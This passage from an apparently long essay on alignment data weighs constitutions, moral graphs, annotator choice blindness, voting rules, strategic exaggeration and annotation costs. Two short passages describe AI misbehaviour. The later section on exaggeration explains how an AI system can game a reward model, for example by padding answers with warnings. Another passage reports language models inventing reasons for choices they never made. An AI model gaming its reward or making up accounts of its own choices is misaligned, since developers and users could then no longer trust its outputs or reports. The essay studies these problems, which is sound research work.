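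A developer can also supply reasons of its own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. For instance, when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution still keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

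A model that has learned the purpose of a principle can check whether that purpose applies to an unfamiliar case. According to Dietrich and List's theory, this should help because the reason identifies which property of the old cases mattered. But these are the company's reasons, and they contain no information about why an annotator or a user preferred one answer to another.

### Moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interview people about their reasons instead of attaching reasons to comparisons. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion for choosing that isn't merely a means to something else. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately is a value, but needing one that is open is not.

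In the trial, a chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant how an AI should respond to one of three people: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, or someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, or about a time they had lived by that value.

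It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card until satisfied. Cards are more specific than words like "honesty", which may mean noticing doubts about a claim to one person and noticing how a listener could misunderstand to another.

The team then asked which values people consider wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress, if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. It might clarify what was important about the other value, or balance it against a further concern. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people moving from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the team added an arrow from the first value to the second. For instance, participants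 thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

Together the cards and arrows form a moral graph. To find the leading values for a context, the team used PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. Up to an overall scale, the score of a value $v$ is

$$s(v) = 1 + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose participants consider value A wiser than three others, E wiser than two others, and D wiser than A alone. Counting arrows puts A first and D last. PageRank gives D a score of 4.0, A 3.6 and E 2.7, because D improves on a value that had already improved on three.

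PageRank can place a rare insight above a popular opinion. In the abortion scenario, participants who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, its PageRank position improved, while its position by direct votes got slightly worse. This is encouraging, but it is only one value in one scenario. PageRank also assumes that judgements chain together. If some people put A above B and others put B above D, both judgements count in A's favour, even though the people who chose A may never have considered D.

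The trial recruited 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. Participants also rated the process more highly than one in which people vote on one another's statements.

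These figures show that people with very different politics can accept the same graph. This may be because the interviews uncovered values they share despite their different slogans, or because GPT-4 wrote cards so agreeable that hardly anyone would object to them.

In a check by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants picked cards written for other scenarios as wise for their own scenario 38.3% of the time, and cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards were too general to fit any particular scenario.

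The stories raise a similar doubt, which the team acknowledges. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant may have approved of the change because the story was persuasive. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would test this. If they also approved of people moving from D to A, the arrow would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

### Structured values or free text

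*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for this kind of structure, covering institutions as well as AI systems. Its main authors include the creators of the moral graph. A recommender system reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to an engagement figure, which becomes a count of daily users for the company and then quarterly revenue for investors. Each step loses some of what the user cared about. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to each other, but leave open which ones people should hold.

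Edelman and colleagues think free text is a poor alternative to preferences. Suppose a constitution tells an AI to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't determine whether the AI should give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. If something goes wrong and the developer adds "but be safe", the AI might start refusing to give any medical advice. Free text can also contain slogans and vague wishes, such as "The AI should be fun", a statement from an earlier public consultation.

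They describe several ways to add structure. A developer can restrict what a value may be about, as the values cards do, or accept a norm only if a community actually practises it. A developer can also test whether a value remains useful from many people's standpoints, or require each new value to improve on an old one, as the arrows in a moral graph do.

This criticism is convincing against one-line principles, but less so against text that gives its reasons. If the constitution said that help should serve what the student is trying to achieve by taking the course, the AI would have good grounds for explaining the concepts. Values cards are also text, so a language model still has to interpret them, for example by deciding what counts as an opportunity to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge.

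The clearer advantage of a moral graph is that people can inspect it. Someone who objects to an answer can look up which value the AI applied, in what context, and how many participants thought it wiser than the alternatives. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The 2024 trial built a graph but left training a model on it for later work, so it can't show whether the graph's structure produces better answers than a well-explained constitution.

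### People can explain choices they did not make

All these methods assume that people's stated reasons are related to their choices. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In later work on choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

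*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with preference annotation. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a new page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the rejected answer and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

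So a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but the experiment doesn't show that all explanations are invented. The justification page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember two unfamiliar texts that didn't matter to them personally. Some who hadn't reported a swap still gave explanations that matched their original choice. People might do better if they could see both answers while explaining or, as Wu recommends, if they named their criteria before choosing.

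The language model that processes the explanations can also invent reasons. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive" but praised it as focused and clear after being told it had preferred that answer.

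A model that summarises thousands of human explanations could make a less obvious version of this mistake by producing the principles it was already likely to produce, whatever the annotators wrote. The developer can test for this by swapping in explanations from other comparisons. If the model still produces much the same principles, they didn't come from the annotators' reasons.

Klingefjord and colleagues asked people to approve the card summarizing their values. This is a sensible safeguard, but people who don't notice a swapped answer might also approve a card that misstates their values. Mixing in some cards from other participants would show how reliable their approval is.

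### Do stated reasons predict later choices?

Choices have some of the same problems as explanations, so discarding explanations would not leave the developer with trustworthy data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often respond without holding a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

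An invented reason can be a better guide to what a person wants than the true cause of their choice. The shoppers chose stockings partly by position, but none of them would have wanted a shop assistant to conclude that they like whatever is on the right. If they said they wanted a fine knit, and would stand by that later, the assistant should look for a fine knit. Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that motivate a person from the reasons that ought to, and a developer may find the reasons a person endorses on reflection more useful than an accurate account of what caused the choice.

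A developer who takes this view still has to decide what to do when reasons and choices conflict. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied a Dutch consultation on energy policy in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options. Of the participants, 876 explained at least one of their choices.

Suppose someone gives 40 points to storing energy, an option that other participants linked to cost, landscape and self-determination. Based on the points alone, all three values would get equal credit. If this person explains the choice only in terms of the landscape, but their other choices rank cost higher, one of the team's methods stops counting the 40 points as support for cost. Favouring the explanation when it conflicted with the choices improved the estimates of people's values.

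The team also tried to find the most informative people to question by choosing those whose points and explanations conflicted most. This worked about as well as standard ways of choosing whom to ask. In the first experiment, the team measured success by agreement with human evaluators. These evaluators may share the assumption that people mean what they write, so the result doesn't show that the explanations would predict people's next choices.

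A developer can test whether people's explanations add information to their choices. Suppose 200 annotators all prefer the longer of two replies, and half cite its tone and half its detail. The developer then shows everyone a short, friendly reply and a long, dismissive one. If 80% of those who cited tone and 40% of those who cited detail pick the short reply, the explanations contain information that the first choice did not, because everyone had made the same first choice. If 60% of each group pick it, the explanations don't help predict this choice.

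People may act on a reason after inventing it, so a successful prediction would not prove that the stated reason caused the original choice. Wu cites experiments in which people came to prefer a face after being wrongly told they had chosen it, and in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. To measure this effect, the developer could ask half of the annotators for their reasons only after the second choice. If the others, who gave their reasons before the second choice, pick the friendly reply more often, then writing the explanation has changed what they choose. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have wanted to appear consistent. Repeating the choice a few weeks later, when they have probably forgotten what they wrote, would help to tell the two apart.

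## What does richer information cost?

Explanations, strength ratings and wellbeing surveys can fill gaps in comparison data, but comparisons have advantages. Reading two short answers and choosing one takes about a minute. Annotators don't need a shared scale, since someone who thinks both answers are bad can still say which is worse. Comparisons are also easy to check for consistency. A developer can show the same pair again in the opposite order, or look for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It is harder to tell whether someone who rated an answer 7 out of 10 should have given it a 6.

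Richer data takes longer to collect, can require more examples, is harder to combine across people, and gives people and AI systems new things to game. According to an older objection, some of it can't be collected at all.

### Can anyone compare two people's satisfaction?

In the 1930s many English economists argued that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. Robbins (1932) objected that economics gives no grounds for comparing different people's satisfaction. We can observe that a customer would rather have a loaf than sixpence and that the baker would rather have the sixpence. To say that the customer gains more from the sale than the baker does, we have to assume that their choices reflect amounts of satisfaction and that these amounts can be compared. Robbins thought such assumptions could "never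 be verified by observation or introspection".

Robbins's position was milder than its influence suggests. Robbins objected to presenting comparisons between people as findings of economic science. The economics site Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997) called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

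Sen's reply was that rough comparisons are often enough. When Rome burned, nobody needed an exact measure of satisfaction to judge that Nero gained less than all the other Romans lost. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, set out a range of assumptions between full comparability and none. Roughly, let $w_i$ be the rate at which we convert person $i$'s units into a common one, and allow every rate that seems defensible. Then $x$ is better than $y$ if

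$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } w$$

In the first case of the earlier 60–40 vote between answers A and B, each of A's 60 supporters gained 0.1 and each of the 40 opponents lost 0.9, for a total gain of 6 and a total loss of 36. If we are sure only that nobody's unit is worth more than twice anybody else's, then even at the rate most favourable to A, the gain is worth 12 against a loss of 36, so B is better. In the second case, everyone had 0.5 at stake, for a total gain of 30 and a total loss of 20. Which answer is better then depends on the rate, so the rule doesn't rank them. A developer could act on the first result and settle the second case by a vote.

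But votes alone don't show how much each person gains or loses, which this calculation requires. A developer has to collect some information about strength of preference before even a rough comparison between people is useful.

### Time, pay and agreement

Whitfill and Slocum relied on their annotators' impression that naming a sum of money took 6–10% longer, but two other teams timed their annotators. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked in two long answers and tick boxes to say why. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 professional annotators to compare replies in short conversations, then explain each choice aloud while watching a replay of what they had done on screen.

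| Extra information | Comparison alone | With the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages with ticked reasons | 419 seconds | 455 seconds |
| Spoken reasons | 56–57 seconds | 333–365 seconds |

Marking passages seems quick partly because the comparison itself was slow. Annotators had to read a source document, a difficult question and both answers, and the marking then took only another 36 seconds. Speaking added about five minutes to a choice that took one minute.

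Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour. At that rate a one-minute comparison costs 25 cents, or 27 cents if the person also judges how strong their preference is, and a comparison with spoken reasons costs about $1.50.

Full rankings can require less reading than separate comparisons. Someone who ranks nine answers reads nine texts and produces 36 pairs, whereas 36 separate comparisons would mean reading 72 texts. But if the annotator misreads one of the nine answers, the mistake affects the eight pairs that include it.

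Agreement is harder to interpret than cost. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all about which passages to mark. The team points out that it hadn't asked them to mark every flaw, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with another annotator's complaint about it. Numerical ratings can depend heavily on who gives them. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

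People also don't always give the same answer when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but the researchers still tested their models only on the "much better" cases. Strength labels can therefore be useful for choosing which comparisons to use, even if people don't trust them to measure how strong a preference is.

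### How many examples does a richer model need?

Richer labels sometimes require fewer examples. Whitfill and Slocum concluded from their simulation that preference strengths would still beat comparisons even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many of them. However, the simulation used exact strengths, which no annotator can supply.

CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage with human feedback. They had a language model rewrite each passage that an annotator disliked, which gave pairs of answers that differed mainly in the fault the annotator had pointed out. They then trained one model on 277 of these pairs and another on 277 ordinary comparisons. The first model's Elo rating was 155 points higher, which corresponds to beating the second about 71% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from 263 human judgements spread over seven models. The result is plausible,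 though, because it is easier to tell what to change when two answers differ in only one respect.

Noise can cancel the advantage. If single judgements of a quantity vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, an average with standard error $e$ takes

$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

judgements. A strength rating that is twice as noisy as another kind of judgement therefore needs four times as many examples to reach the same precision.

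A model also needs more examples when it has more things to estimate. If 1,000 people vote on two answers, A and B, and split about evenly, the share who prefer A has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If 500 of those people are younger and 500 are older, the difference between the two groups' shares has a standard error of 3.2 points, and reducing that to 1.6 takes 4,000 people. Estimating the share separately for each of ten groups, as precisely as for everyone together, takes ten times as much data.

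Adding criteria can increase the number of unknowns even faster. With 20 criteria, there are 20 weights to learn, plus 190 more if the model allows each pair of criteria to interact. For example, bluntness might matter less when the answer is also warm. Developers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that people or criteria resemble one another, but this causes errors when they don't.

### No agreed way to add it up

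There is no agreed rule for combining different kinds of feedback into the one number that training needs. For example, one annotator might give a reply 7 out of 10, another might write "a bit cold", and a third might rank it above one alternative but be unable to decide about a second.

Even if everyone gives ratings, the result depends on how people use the scale. Suppose Ana gives answer A a 9 and answer B a 3, while Ben and Cara each give A a 5 and B a 7. Adding the ratings puts A ahead, 19 to 17. If the developer first rescales the ratings so that the gap between the two answers is the same for each person, B wins because two of the three people prefer it. Ana may care three times as much about the difference as Ben and Cara do, or she may just tend to use extreme numbers.

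More precise ratings alone don't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. Sen proved that it still holds when we know exactly how strong each person's preferences are, as long as we can't compare that strength between people. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider richer information, including such comparisons, the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

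Comparisons are not free of the problem either. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, and a third rule, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of them, A's over B, so B wins. Each rule has defenders, but reward modelling leaves no choice of rule because its loss function already implies the Borda count.

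When annotators leave answers unranked, the developer also has to choose how to treat the gaps. Suppose three annotators rank the answers C, A, B, and three others prefer A to B but can't rank C. If the developer treats the missing answer as last, A wins the Borda count with 9 points to C's 6. If the developer ignores the missing comparisons, C comes first because it has won every comparison it took part in. Both treatments seem reasonable, and the annotators haven't said which they meant.

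Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative and usable in training. In 2024, they thought open-ended written comments met the first two conditions but not the third. Language models can now turn comments into principles or scores, but they can also replace the annotators' reasons with different ones.

Some rules are also hard to compute. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding this ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A computer can try all 362,880 orders of nine answers, but 20 principles in a constitution have about 2.4 billion billion orders. Averages, medians and Borda scores take almost no time to compute, so for most training data, choosing a rule is harder than computing its result.

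### Exaggeration

In a majority vote between two answers, nobody gains by lying about which one they prefer. If the result also depends on how strongly people prefer an answer, they can gain by exaggerating.

Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate a response from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, and reporting this would make the average 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they think is right. If the developer uses the median, the third person gains nothing by lying, because the median is 6 either way.

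The median is safe because it ignores how far below 6 the third rating is, but that means it also ignores real strength of feeling. The result would be 6 whether the third person found the response dangerous or only slightly weak.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes and no element of chance, either one person decides everything or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. (The median avoids this because the theorem allows people to have any preferences, while the example assumes that everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own rating.) Rankings can therefore be manipulated too, but they limit what a dishonest voter can do, while someone who can name any sum of money has no such limit. Capping the sums helps, but if everyone then reports the maximum, the ratings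 provide no more information than votes and take longer to collect.

Charging people could discourage exaggeration. Suppose two people would each gain $1 from option A and a third would gain $1.50 from option B. A has the higher total, but if the third person claims a gain of $3, B wins. If anyone who changes the outcome must pay what the others lose as a result, the third person would owe $2 for something worth $1.50, so they would do better to tell the truth. However, real payments would give more influence to people with more money.

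Annotators with no stake in the answers have little reason to exaggerate. They are more likely to respond to how the developer pays them. Whitfill and Slocum gave bonuses for accuracy, which they measured by agreement between annotators. An annotator could try to earn the bonus by guessing what the others would say, which is the wrong incentive if the developer wants to know how strongly that annotator feels. Exaggeration is a bigger danger when users or the public supply the feedback and care about the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by answering as though they had different values, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows each annotator to gain slightly by doing this.

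The AI can also exploit the measure without intending to deceive. A system that maximises predicted willingness to pay may learn to make its answers sound like expensive advice, and one rewarded for caution may learn to add warnings. Suppose 100 possible answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will typically be about 2.5 points too high. If a richer reward model has errors twice as large, the overestimate doubles to 5. Using several signals helps if their errors are unrelated. Averaging two signals with errors of 1 point each cuts the overestimate from 2.5 to about 1.8, because an answer that scores too high on one will often not do so on the other.

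### Showing an AI what you want, or telling it

Written instructions are richer than choices, but they aren't always more useful. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. They gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's past choices and another copy the person's instructions. Each copy predicted what the person would pick in 13 new, similar lotteries. People had a reason to write good instructions because the AI's picks could determine their bonus.

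| What the AI saw | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two difficult choices were enough to match the instructions, as were two choices from sets designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone chooses the same options in those cases.

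The instructions that Claude wrote from a person's choices predicted almost as well as the choices did, so text can convey preferences, and people mostly had trouble putting theirs into words. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those that people wrote. Results also varied from person to person, with 28% doing better with their own instructions and 46% with their choices. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% correctly picked which would work better for them, which was not significantly better than guessing.

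This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't assume an explanation is worth more than another choice. But lotteries are well suited to learning from choices, because they differ only in their prizes and probabilities, and the new ones closely resembled the old. A standard economic model based on each person's attitude to risk predicted 75% of the choices, about as many as Claude. When there is so little to learn about a person, a few choices can reveal most of it. A chatbot's answers differ in far more ways, and someone who writes "I have diabetes, so never suggest skipping meals" warns of a danger that may not have come up in any earlier choice.

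The experiment also used people's later choices as the correct answers, so it can't establish which kind of information better reflects what people would want on reflection. Ellis and Huang mention impatience as one reason people's choices might differ from their considered preferences. The instructions were also general, so the experiment didn't measure how much is gained by asking annotators why they made a particular choice.

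### What 1,000 hours would buy

Suppose a developer has $15,000 for annotation. At $15 an hour, that buys 1,000 hours, or 60,000 one-minute comparisons. If judging the strength of each preference adds 8% to the time per comparison, the same budget buys about 55,600, which makes standard errors about 4% larger.

To see when this is worthwhile, suppose the developer divides the comparisons among 600 kinds of prompt and wants to know, for each kind, how much better one style of answer is than another. That leaves 100 comparisons per kind. When people are nearly evenly split, 100 choices estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. But the choices may also contain a bias $b$, for instance because one style has faults that are easier to spot. Suppose the richer judgements measure the same gap without the bias. With $m$ richer judgements in place of $n$ choices,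 they give the smaller expected squared error when

$$b^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{m} - \frac{4}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one richer judgement. (The 4 is the corresponding figure for choices, whose noise is 2 points.)

| What annotators provide | Judgements in 1,000 hours | Standard error for each kind of prompt | Bias above which it beats choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 60,000 | 0.20 | – |
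| Strength, as noisy as choices | 55,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Strength, twice as noisy | 55,600 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Choices with five minutes of reasons | 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

If strength judgements are as precise as choices, they are almost always worth 8% more time, because a bias of only 0.06, which would turn an even split into 51–49, is enough to justify it. If they are twice as noisy, they are worth the time only when the bias is large enough to turn an even split into 59–41. Asking for reasons is worth the extra time only when the bias would turn an even split into 61–39, and that figure is optimistic because it assumes that explanations remove the bias completely.

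The case for richer data gets stronger as the budget grows. Ten times as many hours would reduce the noise in the last column by a factor of about three but leave the bias unchanged. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons should probably spend any extra money on collecting more, but one with millions has much less to gain from that.

### Three ways to spend less

The developer can collect richer information about only some of the answers. Spending 900 hours on plain comparisons and 100 on comparisons with reasons would give 54,000 plain comparisons and 1,000 with reasons. The standard errors from the plain comparisons would be only about 5% larger than if all 1,000 hours had gone to them. The developer could then use the small sample to find out which differences people care about and to adjust the scores for the rest. Zhao and colleagues suggest a design of this kind, with a few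 strength judgements alongside many comparisons.

The sample has to include the cases that matter. If one comparison in 1,000 involves dangerous advice, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer could instead draw half the sample from medical and legal prompts, and give those prompts less weight when calculating averages for all users. Even then, lessons from a few dozen dangerous answers may not apply to kinds of danger missing from the sample.

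A second way to save money is to have an AI produce the labels, which costs far less than hiring people. A study by He and colleagues tested how well AI judges could predict the choices of individual annotators, who could pick A, B or neither. Without any information about the annotator, the judges correctly predicted 45% of choices about which reply was less harmful and 50% of choices about which was more helpful. Guessing would give 33%. With the team's recommended setup, which included eight of the annotator's earlier judgements with spoken reasons, accuracy was 58% and 56%. Averaged over all the setups, though, the judges did not significantly beat a rule that always predicted the person's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges were right only about 36% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but AI labels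 seem least reliable for the people whose views already tend to get lost in pooled data.

Human labels on a small sample can correct the average of an AI's labels. Suppose an AI labels 100,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 70% of them. People then label a random 1,000 of those pairs and prefer the longer answer in 62%, while the AI prefers it in 70% of the same 1,000. Subtracting the 8-point difference from the AI's overall average gives a corrected estimate of 62%. If the AI and the people agree on 85% of the pairs they both labeled, the margin of error is about ±2.3 percentage points, compared with ±3.0 from the human labels alone. If they agree on only 70%, the margin is ±3.4, which is worse than using the human labels alone. Giving the AI's labels less weight avoids making the estimate worse. Two annotators often agree on no more than 70% of pairs, so even a large number of AI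 labels may add little precision.

The third option is to use the richer data only for auditing, as a developer might use a wellbeing survey. The recommendation from He and colleagues is to collect spoken reasons where accuracy matters most, such as in checks of safety or fairness. Fifty hours would be enough to collect 500 judgements with reasons. If annotators always recognise a fault when they see it, a random sample of 500 conversations has a 99% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations, but only a 39% chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.1%.

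Auditors can read 500 explanations without turning them into a score, so they don't need a rule for combining them. An exaggerated complaint prompts them to check further instead of changing the reward. But if they report that the chatbot sounds dismissive, the developer still has to fix it by collecting comparisons about tone or writing a rubric for it, and then training the model again.
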